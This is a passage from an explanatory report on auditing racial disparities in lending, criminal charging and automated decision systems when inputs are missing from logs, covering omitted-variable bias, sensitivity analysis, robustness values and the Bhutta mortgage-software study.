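| Applicants | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Difference | Black odds of denial divided by white odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the problem | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| With the problem | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 3.0 |
| All | 50% | 60.7% | 10.7 points | 1.5 |

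Race triples the odds of denial in each half, but an auditor who can't see the problem gets a ratio of only 1.5. The auditor's figure of 10.7 percentage points is still correct, since it is the average of 15 and 6.4. The lower ratio describes how the odds differ across all applicants, not among applicants with the same problems.

This pull toward zero can counteract the bias from an unequally distributed input. If a factor raises denials and is more common among Black applicants, omitting it would push a linear estimate up but may push a logistic coefficient either way. To predict the direction of the bias, an auditor should measure the disparity in percentage points.

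### The direction of bias in real lending data

Missing inputs can hide a racial gap as well as exaggerate one, so a regulator who finds no gap in an incomplete file can't safely stop there. Critics of lending studies usually assume that missing inputs exaggerate discrimination. Dietrich recounts the dispute over a 1992 study of Boston mortgages, which accounted for 38 factors and found Black and Hispanic applicants about 60 percent more likely to be denied than similar white applicants. Critics said it omitted the applicant's net worth, whether the bank could verify the application, and whether the applicant met the bank's credit standards. When they added such information, the estimated effect of race shrank or disappeared.

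Dietrich could test the assumption as an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. OCC examiners can interview a bank's underwriters, read its policies and open its loan files. In 18 examinations, they had built a logistic model of each bank's denials, intended to include every economic factor the bank used. Dietrich treated these models as complete and deleted variables to see how the race coefficients changed. He kept the loan-to-value ratio, the debt-to-income ratio, the credit score and the publicly reported fields wherever the bank's model used them. The variables he deleted, 2 to 14 per bank, were the kind that outside researchers often lack.

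In 5 of the 18 examinations, those extra variables improved the model's fit more than the ratios and credit scores did. The 18 models contained 31 race coefficients, because some compared several minority groups with white applicants.

| Effect on the race coefficients | One variable deleted at a time (189 comparisons) | All extra variables deleted (31 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient rose | 105 (56%) | 23 (74%) |
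| Coefficient fell | 84 (44%) | 8 (26%) |
| Statistically significant upward bias | 72 (38%) | 22 (71%) |
| Statistically significant downward bias | 46 (24%) | 7 (23%) |
| No significant bias | 71 (38%) | 2 (6%) |

The study reports 51.9 percent for the 71 comparisons with no significant bias, but 71 of 189 is 37.6 percent. The significance tests treat the complete and incomplete models as independent, although both use the same applications. Dietrich expects this to make the tests miss some real differences.

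The critics were therefore right more often than not, since a researcher who lacks all of the extra variables is more likely to overestimate the racial gap than to underestimate it. But about a quarter of the coefficients moved the other way, so an incomplete model may show no racial gap when one exists. Dietrich concludes that a regulator can't rely on the usual direction in any particular examination.

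Knowing which variable was missing hardly helped predict the direction of the bias. Deleting the number of past mortgage delinquencies, which six of the models included, raised the race coefficient 53 percent of the time, close to chance, even though the sign seems easy to predict for this variable. Among the variables that appeared in at least two examinations, only one always moved the coefficients in the same direction. Leaving out compensating factors, meaning strengths that offset a weakness elsewhere in the application, always made the gap look larger.

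Some of the downward changes probably occurred because the models were logistic. If race raised the odds of denial at a bank, deleting an input that was equally common in all groups would lower the coefficient on race, even though the gap in percentage points would stay the same. The study also reports how often the coefficients moved up or down but not how far, so an auditor can't use it to predict the size of the correction.

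For seven of the banks, examiners had also read the files of applicants whose outcomes the model predicted badly, then corrected the data. They mostly removed applications with unusual features that no standard field records. Without these corrections, 8 of the 10 race coefficients were biased upward and 2 downward. An incomplete model also does poorly at selecting files for review. Across all 18 examinations, the models without the extra variables missed 254 of the 1,281 applications that the complete models would have flagged for review and unnecessarily flagged 773 others.

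## Set limits on the bias when the input cannot be recovered

An auditor who lacks an input can't measure its effect on the decision or its imbalance between racial groups, so both parts of the bias formula are unknown. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor tries different values for them and calculates how strong an unrecorded factor must be to change a conclusion. Strezhnev recounts an early example from 1959, when Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strongly a hidden trait would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer to explain why smokers get lung cancer more often.

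Impact and imbalance are easy to reason about when the missing input is a yes-or-no fact, but harder to use for a résumé, a bank balance, or several missing inputs at once. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrote the formula in terms of two percentages.

### The two shares

The decision share is the fraction of the leftover variation in decisions that the missing input would explain. To find the leftover variation, the auditor predicts decisions from race and the logged inputs and takes the variance of the prediction errors. If adding the missing input would cut that variance by 5 percent, the decision share is 5 percent.

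The race share is the equivalent figure for a regression that predicts race from the logged inputs. It is high if the missing input would help someone guess an applicant's race even after seeing everything in the log. Statisticians call both shares partial R² values. The largest possible bias is then

√( A × B / (1 − B) ) × s_decision / s_race

where A is the decision share, B is the race share, and the two s terms are the standard deviations of the errors in the two regressions. For a single missing input that enters the regression linearly, the bias is exactly this size. For several inputs together, including nonlinear effects, it is at most this size. The formula does not give the direction.

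In the invented lender's log, a regression of denial on race and credit band gives an adjusted gap of 5.5 percentage points. The standard deviations of the errors are 0.324 for denial and 0.466 for race, a ratio of 0.694. Suppose the auditor believes that the missing input explains at most 5 percent of the leftover variation in denials and 2 percent of the leftover variation in race. The bias is then at most √(0.05 × 0.02 / 0.98) × 0.694, or 2.2 points, so the direct effect is between 3.3 and 7.7 points. The 95 percent interval, which also allows for sampling error, runs from 0.9 to 10.2 points.

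| Strength of the missing input | Decision share | Race share | Largest bias | Range for the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's guess | 5% | 2% | 2.2 points | 3.3 to 7.7 points |
| Equal shares, just enough to erase the gap | 7.7% | 7.7% | 5.5 points | 0 to 11.1 points |
| Low reserves, as the lender's rule uses them | 100% | 0.63% | 5.5 points | 0 to 11.1 points |

The 7.7 percent in the middle row is what Cinelli and Hazlett call the robustness value. Anyone can calculate it from a published regression by dividing the t-value of the race coefficient by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of cases) to get f:

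robustness value = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

A missing input can't erase the gap if its shares of the leftover variation in race and in denials are both below the robustness value. But an input can be below that value on one share and far above it on the other, as the lender's reserves are. Reserves explain every denial in the high band, and therefore all the leftover variation in denials, so a race share of 0.63 percent is enough to produce the whole gap. An auditor who reported only the robustness value would make the gap look like fairly sturdy evidence of a direct effect when that effect is zero.

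Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting that 0.63 percent, as the result for an extreme scenario in which the missing input explains all the remaining variation in the decision. This scenario may be needlessly pessimistic when a person makes the decision, but it is the ordinary case for a system that follows a fixed rule.

The method as described applies to linear regression. *Long Story Short*, by Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, derives similar bounds for a broad class of estimates, including those from machine-learning models.

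### Recorded factors as yardsticks

Few people can judge whether a missing input might explain 2 percent or 10 percent of the leftover variation in race. An auditor can more easily argue that the input matters no more than some recorded factor, so Cinelli and Hazlett convert such claims into limits on how much of the leftover variation in race and in the decision the input could explain.

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, where government aircraft and a militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People who had been injured scored 0.097 higher than others in the same village on a 0-to-1 scale of favorable attitudes toward peace. The robustness value was 13.9 percent. An unrecorded trait could bias this estimate if it influenced both who got hurt and what they thought. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that it is hard to think of a trait that predicted injury better than sex did,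 because the attackers knew almost nothing else about individuals and the militia targeted women for sexual violence. A missing factor as strong as sex would reduce the estimate to 77 percent of its original size, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 32 percent.

The yardstick works there because of what the researchers knew about the attacks. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against using whatever factors happen to be in the data, since comparison with a weak factor makes any result look robust. They also decline to set a threshold for an acceptable robustness value. In their view, a value of 15 percent offers little reassurance if nobody knows what drives the remaining variation.

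The calculation also needs care, because the missing input distorts the yardstick. Researchers often take a recorded factor's shares straight from the regression, but those come from a model that already lacks the input. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case with no true effect, in which the missing factor was exactly as strong as the recorded one. Omitting it produced a false effect of 0.5 and halved the recorded factor's apparent influence on the outcome. The raw yardstick implied that a missing factor of equal strength would still leave an effect of 0.31. Their corrected version gave zero, the right answer. For the race share, the correction is to use

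B = k × R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the recorded factor's own share and k is how many times as strong the missing input might be. The decision share needs a similar but more complicated correction.

### What the charging estimate can withstand

Gaebler and colleagues applied this method to the county's charging data, which lacked forensic evidence. They worked out which combinations of shares could reverse the sign of each estimate, then compared five sets of recorded factors with that threshold.

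| Missing factor as strong as | Race estimate (−0.8 points) | Gender estimate (2.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Could not reverse it | Could not reverse it |
| Whether a weapon was involved | Could not reverse it | Could not reverse it |
| Alleged offenses | Far above the threshold | Near the threshold |
| District | Far above the threshold | Near the threshold |
| Everything except the alleged offenses | Far above the threshold | Far above the threshold |

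In the last case, adding the missing factor could produce a race effect of more than 13 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues still interpret their results as evidence that perceived race and gender have "limited effects" on charging in the county, and call the estimates "moderately robust".

The table alone neither supports nor refutes that reading. The published confidence interval implies a robustness value of only about 1 percent for race, but the sign of any estimate close to zero is easy to reverse, and a change from −0.8 to +0.5 points would still leave a small effect. It is more useful to ask how strong a missing factor must be to hide a large effect. By the same formula, a factor that explains equal shares of the leftover variation in charging and in race would need to explain about 5 percent of each for the true effect to be −5 points, and about 7 percent of each for it to be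 +5.

An omitted input can produce nearly as much bias when one of those percentages is lower and the other is higher. Suppose forensic evidence exists in about half of all cases, raises the chance of a charge by 40 percentage points, and is 10 points more common for one racial group among otherwise similar cases. The bias is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 points, so the true effect could be −4.8 or +3.2 points. Yet the evidence would explain only about 1 percent of the leftover variation in race.

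Gaebler and colleagues' description suggests that they calculated the yardsticks from raw shares, which Cinelli and Hazlett advise against. Correcting this would move criminal history and weapons closer to the threshold, though probably not by much if these factors are only weakly related to race. The alleged offenses, however, may be too strong a yardstick, because they are a whole set of variables and one missing item might not match all of them together.

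"Limited effects" is therefore a judgment about information missing from the file. Gaebler and colleagues say that such conclusions must rest largely on expertise and intuition. Their conclusion is reasonable if "limited" allows for several points in either direction and if no missing factor has an effect comparable to that of the offense or the district. The regression gives a reader who doubts the second condition no reason to accept it.

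### Treatment rates among people at high risk

An auditor who wants to measure the unjustified gap can use a different method when the missing information concerns risk. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) ask whether patients who would die without a treatment receive it at the same rate in every racial group. Nobody can know whether a treated patient would have died without the treatment. Doctors may also have acted on signs of risk that the records omit.

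Byun and colleagues use records from before the treatment existed to estimate how the risk of death without treatment depends on recorded characteristics. Later records show who got the treatment. Combining the two periods requires assuming that patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk without treatment in both. It also requires assuming that, within each racial group, the patients who would die without treatment have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.

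Simple arithmetic then limits the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50 people. At most 10 of those treatments went to patients who would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients in need were treated, or 44 to 56 percent. In general, if t is the share of patients treated and r is the share who would die without treatment,

(t + r − 1) / r ≤ treatment rate among those in need ≤ t / r

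with 0 and 1 as the outer limits.

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. If 50 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50, the formula allows the share of patients in need who were treated to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Now suppose that 50 of the patients are older, 45 of them would die without treatment, and doctors treat 45 of them. Of the 50 younger patients, 5 would die without treatment and doctors treat 5. At least 40 of the older patients in need were then treated, so the share for all patients in need is at least 80 percent. These limits hold however strongly unrecorded risk factors influenced the doctors.

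The study applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, using US health records from 76 centers covering 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of them with confirmed infections. The analysis was restricted to eligible outpatients who had tested positive. Deaths were so rare that the basic limits were useless. If 1 percent of patients would die without the drug and 10 percent get it, the treated group could include all of the patients who needed it or none of them.

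Byun and colleagues therefore added an assumption. Among patients with the same records, the chance of treatment for those who would survive and for those who would die can differ by at most a factor L. The limits become

t / (r + L(1 − r)) ≤ treatment rate among those in need ≤ t / (r + (1 − r)/L)

When deaths are rare, this range is roughly t/L to t × L. If 10 percent of similar patients get the drug (t) and L is 1.11, the rate among those in need is between about 9.0 and 11.1 percent.

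Black patients in need had a lower treatment rate than white patients in need for every L up to 1.11, and a lower rate than Asian patients for every L up to 1.21. Beyond those values the ranges overlap. To judge how large these values are, Byun and colleagues trained a model to predict treatment and compared its predictions for each patient with diabetes marked as present and as absent. The predicted chance of treatment never changed by more than a factor of 1.09. They conclude that the disparities are real unless some unrecorded factor has more influence than diabetes.

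For Black and white patients, the margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is thin and depends on the choice of diabetes as the comparison condition. The comparison is also informal, and it sets one condition against L, which has to cover all the unrecorded signs of risk together. COVID-19 also makes the assumptions linking the two periods less plausible, because new variants and vaccination changed who was likely to die.

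However, the worst case described by L is hard to believe. For the gap to disappear, unrecorded signs of danger would have to make doctors more likely to treat Black patients and less likely to treat white ones. If those signs changed treatment by the same factor in both groups, the relative gap would remain whatever the value of L, because deaths are so rare. The finding is therefore probably more robust to unrecorded risk than one would conclude from 1.11 alone.

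An auditor could use the same design for a system that allocates housing aid if someone recorded who became homeless before the aid existed or in a similar area without it. Lending is a poor fit because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Recent criticism of yardsticks

Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, count eleven ways to measure how important missing factors are relative to recorded ones, so "as strong as the recorded factors" is ambiguous. They propose an objective test for these measures. Suppose the researcher sees a random selection from a long list of factors. A sensible measure should be close to 1 if the researcher sees exactly half of them, above 1 if most are missing, and below 1 if most are recorded.

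The most popular measure in economics, Emily Oster's 2019 ratio, delta, fails both requirements. Diegert and colleagues prove that the version researchers use when recorded and missing factors are correlated can converge to any value, even when half of the factors are missing. It can also fall as more factors go missing. Part of the problem is how delta combines influence on the treatment with influence on the outcome. In an earlier example from Cinelli and Hazlett, a missing factor has half the influence of a recorded one on both, yet delta equals 1. A researcher who treats 1 as the point where missing and recorded factors matter equally may therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

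Cinelli and Hazlett's measure for the race share passes both tests, although the proof covers only factors that are all weakly and equally correlated with each other. The measure that Diegert and colleagues proposed in a companion paper, *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), passes both under broader conditions. It compares how much the missing and the recorded factors each contribute to predicting the treatment. An exercise with 22 factors from a study of the American frontier gave similar results, and delta often moved in the wrong direction. Diegert and colleagues don't name a single best method, and they have an interest in the comparison because one of the successful measures is their own.

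Inputs are also usually not missing from logs at random, and Diegert and colleagues acknowledge the same about most empirical studies. The public mortgage file omits credit scores because they are sensitive, and a credit score probably matters more to a lender than most of the fields the file includes. A measure that works well when factors are missing at random does not show that the missing input has no more influence than the recorded ones.

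Popdonchev's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Benchmarking the Unobserved* (2026), simulated what happens when that assurance is false. Each dataset had 2,000 people, five equally strong recorded factors and one missing factor unrelated to them. The bound used the corrected yardsticks and assumed that the missing factor was no stronger than the recorded ones. It almost always contained the true bias when the missing factor was weak, but its success rate fell below 95 percent when the missing factor was about 0.8 times as strong as a recorded one, and below 50 percent at 0.94 times.

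A bound that assumes a weak missing factor will fail for a strong one. More worryingly, the usual statistics all looked more reassuring just as the bound began to fail. As the missing factor grew stronger, it added to the leftover variation, so each recorded factor explained a smaller share and the yardstick shrank. When one recorded factor was much stronger than the others, the bound held until the missing factor reached 1.43 on the same scale, although the threat to the estimate was the same.

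When auditors infer race from addresses, they may assign everyone in a neighborhood the same probability of being Black. A missing input can then bias the disparity estimate only through differences between neighborhoods, and Strezhnev shows that the standard robustness value understates how robust the result is. In a study of rising sea levels and attitudes to climate policy, where exposure varied only by county, his correction raised the value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent. The correction does not address errors in the inferred race.

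### When to report a range

An auditor should report a range for the direct effect whenever the system used an unlogged input that might affect decisions and differ by race among people with the same logged inputs. A single figure is enough for the raw gap when the log is complete, or for an adjusted gap that the auditor presents only as a description. It is also enough if outside evidence shows that the missing input is equally common in both groups.

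The best limits come from knowledge of the missing input. Suppose a survey finds that, among people with high credit, low reserves are between 5 and 15 percentage points more common for Black people than for white people. A yes-or-no input can't change anyone's chance of denial by more than 100 points, so the bias in the invented lender's high band is at most 15 points. That band holds 60 percent of applicants and the low band adds no bias, so the overall bias is at most 9 points. If low reserves never help an applicant, the bias can only make the adjusted gap too large. The adjusted gap from stratification was 6 points, so the direct effect is between −3 and 6 points, which is a wide range but doesn't depend on a benchmark.

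Without such evidence, the auditor has to assume limits on the two shares and should say where they came from. If the auditor can defend a limit on the race share but not on the decision share, the auditor should set the decision share to 100 percent. For the lender, a race share of 2 percent then gives a range from −4.4 to 15.4 points, compared with 3.3 to 7.7 under the more optimistic guess. Reporting both ranges shows the reader how much the conclusion depends on the guess. The ranges should also include sampling error, especially in a small log.

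Sometimes the auditor has no basis for setting any limit on the bias, perhaps because the vendor won't say which inputs the system uses. The auditor can still report the adjusted gap and how strong an omitted input would have to be to erase it, but should make no claim about the direct effect of race.

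## Where the comparison with prosecutors fails for model inputs

A survey of reserves put the direct effect of race at the invented lender between −3 and 6 points. The list of inputs to the lender's rule shows that the effect is exactly zero. No such list could show whether race directly affects a prosecutor's decisions, because a prosecutor can usually read the person's race in the file and may respond to it without admitting it.

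Gaebler and colleagues built their framework for human deciders and do not discuss software. When the decider is a model, it may have no way to perceive race. Someone in the audited organization may have chosen its inputs, and those inputs may completely determine its output and may together identify a person's race. The arguments based on these differences are deduced from the framework's definitions, with some support from studies of mortgage software and risk scores.

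### A race-blind system has no direct effect to estimate

Apart from sampling error, the adjusted gap in a prosecutor's decisions is a sum:

adjusted gap = direct effect of race + bias from missing inputs

The analyst sees only the adjusted gap, which is the sum of race's direct effect and the bias from inputs missing from the log. Race has no direct effect in race-blind software, so if the gap is read as a direct effect, all of it is bias. The auditor can therefore measure the bias, which is impossible with a prosecutor. The gap is the combined effect of all the differences between the log and what the software read.

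The 10-point gap in the invented lender's high credit band can still be a real disparity. Calling it "bias" means only that race on the application did not cause it. The lender still denied Black applicants in that band more often, and that difference is unjustified if reserves have no bearing on repayment.

The mimic models from Tan and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning. For the Chicago police score, where the data contained every input the police said they used, the mimic gave race no weight. For COMPAS, where the data probably lack important inputs, the mimic gave race some weight, perhaps because race served as a proxy for the missing inputs. But the two systems differ in other ways, and nobody outside Northpointe can check the COMPAS formula.

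If a mimic has every input, its race term should be flat for any race-blind system, including one that relies on inputs closely correlated with race. A flat race term therefore does not show whether a system is biased without using race, although Tan and colleagues suggest it would. They explain more convincingly why removing race does not remove bias: a credit model can learn from income or education, and the past outcomes it is trained to predict may already reflect discrimination.

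### The mortgage software

The mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2025) uses race-blind software to detect missing inputs. It covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, including about 676,000 from Black applicants and 5.5 million from white applicants. Each application went through one of three programs: Desktop Underwriter, a similar one from Freddie Mac (the other large government-backed buyer of mortgages), or a Federal Housing Administration scorecard. The detailed figures come from the 2024 working paper.

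Bhutta and colleagues write the software's recommendation as

recommendation = g(X, u)

where X stands for the inputs recorded in the mortgage file and u for the inputs that the software considers but the file lacks. The function g is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same recommendation, and race is not among them.

They then compared applicants of different races who were alike on X. They sorted credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios into bands and gave every combination of bands its own term. They also adjusted for income, loan amount, lender, county, month and whether there was a co-applicant, separately for each loan program and purpose. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group received a negative recommendation or a denial than white applicants did.

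| Group | Software, raw gap | Software, adjusted gap | Lenders, raw gap | Lenders, same software recommendation | Lenders, fully adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The argument for missing inputs works by elimination. If the software had used only the recorded factors, X, and the comparison had held X fixed exactly, Black and white applicants would have received the same recommendations. Their recommendations differed, and race cannot be the reason, so Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the missing inputs, u, differ by race. Across all the Black applicants, the 1.5-point gap amounts to about 10,000 more negative recommendations than if the software had treated them like white applicants with the same recorded factors.

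Reserves are one possible explanation. Desktop Underwriter also considers recent credit inquiries, accounts in collection and how much of their available credit applicants use, which a credit score may not fully capture. The regression results don't show which input is responsible. The Black–white gap in recommendations was larger at lower credit scores.

For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the adjusted gap shows only that the effects of the missing inputs roughly cancel or are all small. For example, one group could have lower reserves but fewer accounts in collection. A lender that gave more weight to reserves than the software did might then deny that group more often.

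The elimination argument depends on assumptions about functional form and about proxies. It assumes that race does not reach the software through an unnoticed proxy. The rules forbid the software to use race or neighborhood, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency reviews the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac programs every quarter for compliance with fair-lending law. This makes a hidden proxy for race unlikely, but it does not make every other input legitimate. Bhutta and colleagues call the missing inputs risk or eligibility factors. The 1.5 points would be the same if one of those inputs were correlated with race and useless for predicting default, so the study does not show whether each factor is justified.

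Second, the bands must be narrow enough. All credit scores from 500 to 579 share one band. If Black applicants in that band tend to have lower scores than white applicants, the regression will show a racial gap even if the log omits no inputs. Above 580, the bands are only 10 points wide. The gap persists there, so wide credit-score bands cannot be the whole explanation.

Lenders verify incomes and property values after running the software and may revise them. If the mortgage file holds the revised figure, the software's input is missing even though the file has a column for that variable. Bhutta and colleagues suspect that such revisions may be more common for some racial groups. Part of the 1.5 points could therefore also come from revisions to income or loan-to-value ratios.

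### The inputs to a fixed rule explain all its decisions

Two prosecutors may disagree about the same file, and the same prosecutor may decide it differently on different days. Bhutta and colleagues include an error term for this inconsistency in their equation for lenders but not in the one for software. Rudin and colleagues note that COMPAS scores should contain no noise apart from typing mistakes, because a computer program produces them.

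The inputs missing from a fixed rule's log, together with any rounding or revision of the logged ones, have a decision share of 100 percent, as the invented lender's reserves did. An auditor whose sensitivity analysis assumes that the missing inputs are only as strong as some recorded factor will therefore set the decision share too low.

For the mortgage software, the regression with all the controls, including lender and county, explained only 36 percent of the variation in recommendations. The other 64 percent must come from missing inputs, the width of the bands and other differences between the file and what the software read.

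In a rough calculation from the published averages, with the decision share at 100 percent, the sensitivity formula gives a bias of 1.5 points if the missing inputs explain just 0.06 percent of the leftover variation in whether an applicant is Black or white. Suppose an auditor used the correct race share but took a decision share of 2 percent from some weak recorded factor. The auditor would put the upper bound on the bias at 0.2 points and conclude that race itself caused at least 1.3 of the 1.5 points, when it actually caused none of them.

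A decision share of 100 percent is less alarming when there is little variation left to explain. With the Chicago police data, Tan and colleagues' mimics were typically off by only 14 to 17 points on a scale from 0 to 500, so whatever they lacked could account for little of the variation in the score. The rule also has to be relaxed if the system is partly random or changed during the period, because the missing inputs then explain some but not all of the remaining variation. The auditor needs to know how much of it comes from the randomness or the change.

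### Someone chose the inputs

Gaebler and colleagues hold the incident report fixed because the police wrote it, and they want to isolate the prosecutor's own contribution. A model's inputs are also fixed before it runs, so the same statistical argument applies. The argument about responsibility often does not, because the company being audited may have chosen those inputs. Holding an input fixed then leaves the effect of that choice out of the audit.

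Suppose the invented lender had originally ignored reserves and denied only applicants in the low credit band. It would have denied 50 percent of Black applicants and 35 percent of white applicants, a raw gap of 15 points. Adding reserves to the rule would then have raised the gap to 17 points and led to 410 more denials. With a complete log, the auditor would find an adjusted gap of zero before and after the change. Passing this test does not justify the rule's design, because any fixed, race-blind rule passes it, even one that denies people for reasons unrelated to repayment.

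Developers do change the inputs their systems use. Fannie Mae added rent history to Desktop Underwriter and later replaced the software's factor for self-employment income with a broader one for variable income. Race had no direct effect on the recommendations in either version, but the two versions could recommend different numbers of Black applicants.

Sometimes the organization also produces the value of an input. A loan officer who understated Black applicants' incomes would cause the software to rate them as riskier. An auditor who compared applicants with the same recorded income would miss what the loan officer did. It is as if the prosecutor had written the incident report. Studying successive decisions by one organization seems to pose the same difficulty as studying those by one police officer.

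Bhutta and colleagues looked for this problem in a survey of recent borrowers linked to their loan records. About 39 percent of white borrowers reported an income in a higher bracket than the lender had recorded. The share was lower among Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and after adjustment Black borrowers did not differ significantly from white ones. The result is reassuring but incomplete, because the survey reached only people who got a mortgage and so could not include anyone denied one because of an understated income.

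How much the choice of inputs matters depends on whom the auditor is examining. A bank that runs Desktop Underwriter uses inputs that Fannie Mae chose, much as a prosecutor works from reports that the police wrote. The bank is still responsible for any stricter requirements it adds.

### Many inputs together can identify race

An analyst can never be certain that subset ignorability holds for a prosecutor, but it is guaranteed to hold for a fixed race-blind rule if the analyst recovers every input. People with identical inputs would get identical decisions under either race, so among them those decisions cannot be related to race.

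The same recovery can destroy overlap. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and the system reads yes-or-no facts that are each true of 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, each "yes" multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black by 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5.

| Facts the system reads | Typical Black applicant | Odds that this applicant is Black |
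|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes" | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 "yes", 4 "no" | About 2 to 1 |
| 30 | 18 "yes", 12 "no" | About 11 to 1 |
| 100 | 60 "yes", 40 "no" | About 3,300 to 1 |

No single fact comes close to identifying an applicant's race, but almost no white applicants match a typical Black applicant on 100 facts together. Real inputs repeat much of the same information, so each added fact reveals less about race. However, a system that reads bank transactions or whole documents takes in far more than 100 facts.

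The charging data had good overlap, perhaps partly because the records had a limited set of fields. If the researchers had obtained the full police narratives and tried to match people on every detail, they might have found few matches.

When cases from one racial group have no comparable cases in another, a regression has to extrapolate, and if the fitted curve has the wrong shape, it can produce a nonzero race coefficient even for a race-blind system. Recovering most but not all of the missing inputs can make the estimate worse, because adjusting for factors strongly correlated with race can magnify the bias from the inputs still missing.

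Loss of overlap is a problem when an auditor wants to compare real people or when the system takes race as an input. It doesn't matter for measuring the direct effect of race in a race-blind system, because the list of inputs already shows that this effect is zero.

### When people override the software

The comparison with prosecutors applies again when a person, such as a lender's underwriter, makes the final decision. In the mortgage data, lenders denied about 7 percent of the applications the software recommended and approved about 40 percent of those it did not. They went against the software's recommendation for 15 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants.

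Lenders' decisions can depend on race even when the software they use is race-blind. Among applicants with the same recommendation and the same recorded factors, lenders denied Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap appeared whether or not the software had recommended the applicant. Bhutta and colleagues call such gaps "excess denials". As with gaps in prosecutors' decisions, they could come from race, missing inputs or both.

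To test whether missing inputs contributed, Bhutta and colleagues compared the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants relative to other lenders, after adjusting for the recorded factors. They used only white applicants so that discrimination against minority applicants could not affect the measure. Then they estimated excess denials at each lender, letting the effects of credit score, debt and loan size vary by lender.

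If minority applicants less often meet some unrecorded standard, a lender that applies the standard strictly to everyone should have more excess denials. The data showed this pattern, with correlations between strictness and excess denials of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants.

| | Least strict third of lenders | Strictest third of lenders |
|---|---|---|
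| Average credit score of Black applicants | 675 | 685 |
| Black–white adjusted gap in the software's recommendations | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Black–white adjusted gap in the lenders' denials | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |

The software applies the same rules at every lender, so its recommendations can be used to check whether strict lenders attract riskier applicants. The recommendations gave no sign that strict lenders' applicants were worse on the unrecorded inputs, and the small difference in the table between 1.5 and 1.9 points is not statistically significant. The lenders' positions also hardly changed when Bhutta and colleagues recalculated strictness for people with lower incomes and credit scores, and separately for Black applicants. This suggests that lenders who are strict with typical white applicants are also strict with the kind of applicant who is usually denied.

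In a sample of 48 lenders, borrowers from stricter lenders fell behind on their payments less often in the first year, even when compared with borrowers who had similar credit scores, debt and loan sizes. Strict lenders therefore probably screened people on something that isn't in the file.

Comparison with the race-blind software also kept a correlation from being mistaken for evidence of discrimination. Excess denials of Black applicants were higher in places where people more often searched Google for racially charged terms, by about 0.2 points for each standard deviation in the search rate. The software's adjusted gap was also higher in those places, by about 0.3 points, and local prejudice cannot be the reason because the software did not use applicants' race. Applicants' unrecorded circumstances probably differed more by race there.

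Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the excess denials overstate how much lenders treat people differently because of race. The strictness test supports this less than it appears to, because discrimination could produce the same pattern. Lenders denied about 8 percent of white applicants overall, and the strictness figures imply roughly 4.5 percent at the least strict third of lenders and 17.6 percent at the strictest. If every lender denied Black applicants one-fifth more often than identical white applicants, the gaps would be about 0.9 and 3.5 percentage points, close to the 0.7 and 3.8 the study found. None of the study's checks rules out this explanation, since a lender can both screen on unrecorded risk and discriminate.

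The software's recommendations showed almost no net difference in unrecorded inputs for Hispanic and Asian applicants, yet these groups' excess denials also rose with strictness. Lenders must have been using factors the software ignored, weighing the same factors differently, or treating the applicants differently. They often gave "incomplete application" or verification problems as the reason for denial, but both could result partly from the lender's poor service. Among people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays.

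The software's 1.5-point gap for Black applicants is good evidence that unrecorded inputs differ by race. Those inputs probably explain some of the lenders' 2-point gap, but the study cannot establish how much.

### When the system reads text

A system can respond to signals of race even if it has no field for race. A hiring system built on a language model may read a whole résumé, including the applicant's name and perhaps membership in a Black professional association. Gaebler and colleagues mention names and dialect as signals that could change a human decider's perception of race. They do not discuss language models, but their definition of the direct effect does not require a human decider. If replacing the name changes the model's rating, the model is not race-blind in the relevant sense, even if it is documented as race-blind.

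A log that omits the résumé omits both the applicant's qualifications and signals of race. An adjusted gap could come from either, so the auditor can no longer assume the direct effect is zero.

The effect of race is also harder to define when the input has no field marked "race". An experiment that changes only the name measures only the effect of the name. The model's output might depend on dialect, or on a college that most people associate with Black students, even if it doesn't depend on names. The college may also be evidence of the applicant's training, so changing it changes more than perceived race. The auditor has to specify which signals count as the race presented to the system.

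A system that uses a language model may also weaken the argument about fixed rules. Language models often generate their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get different ratings on different runs. In that case, even the complete input text would not explain every decision.

### Inputs recorded less completely for one group

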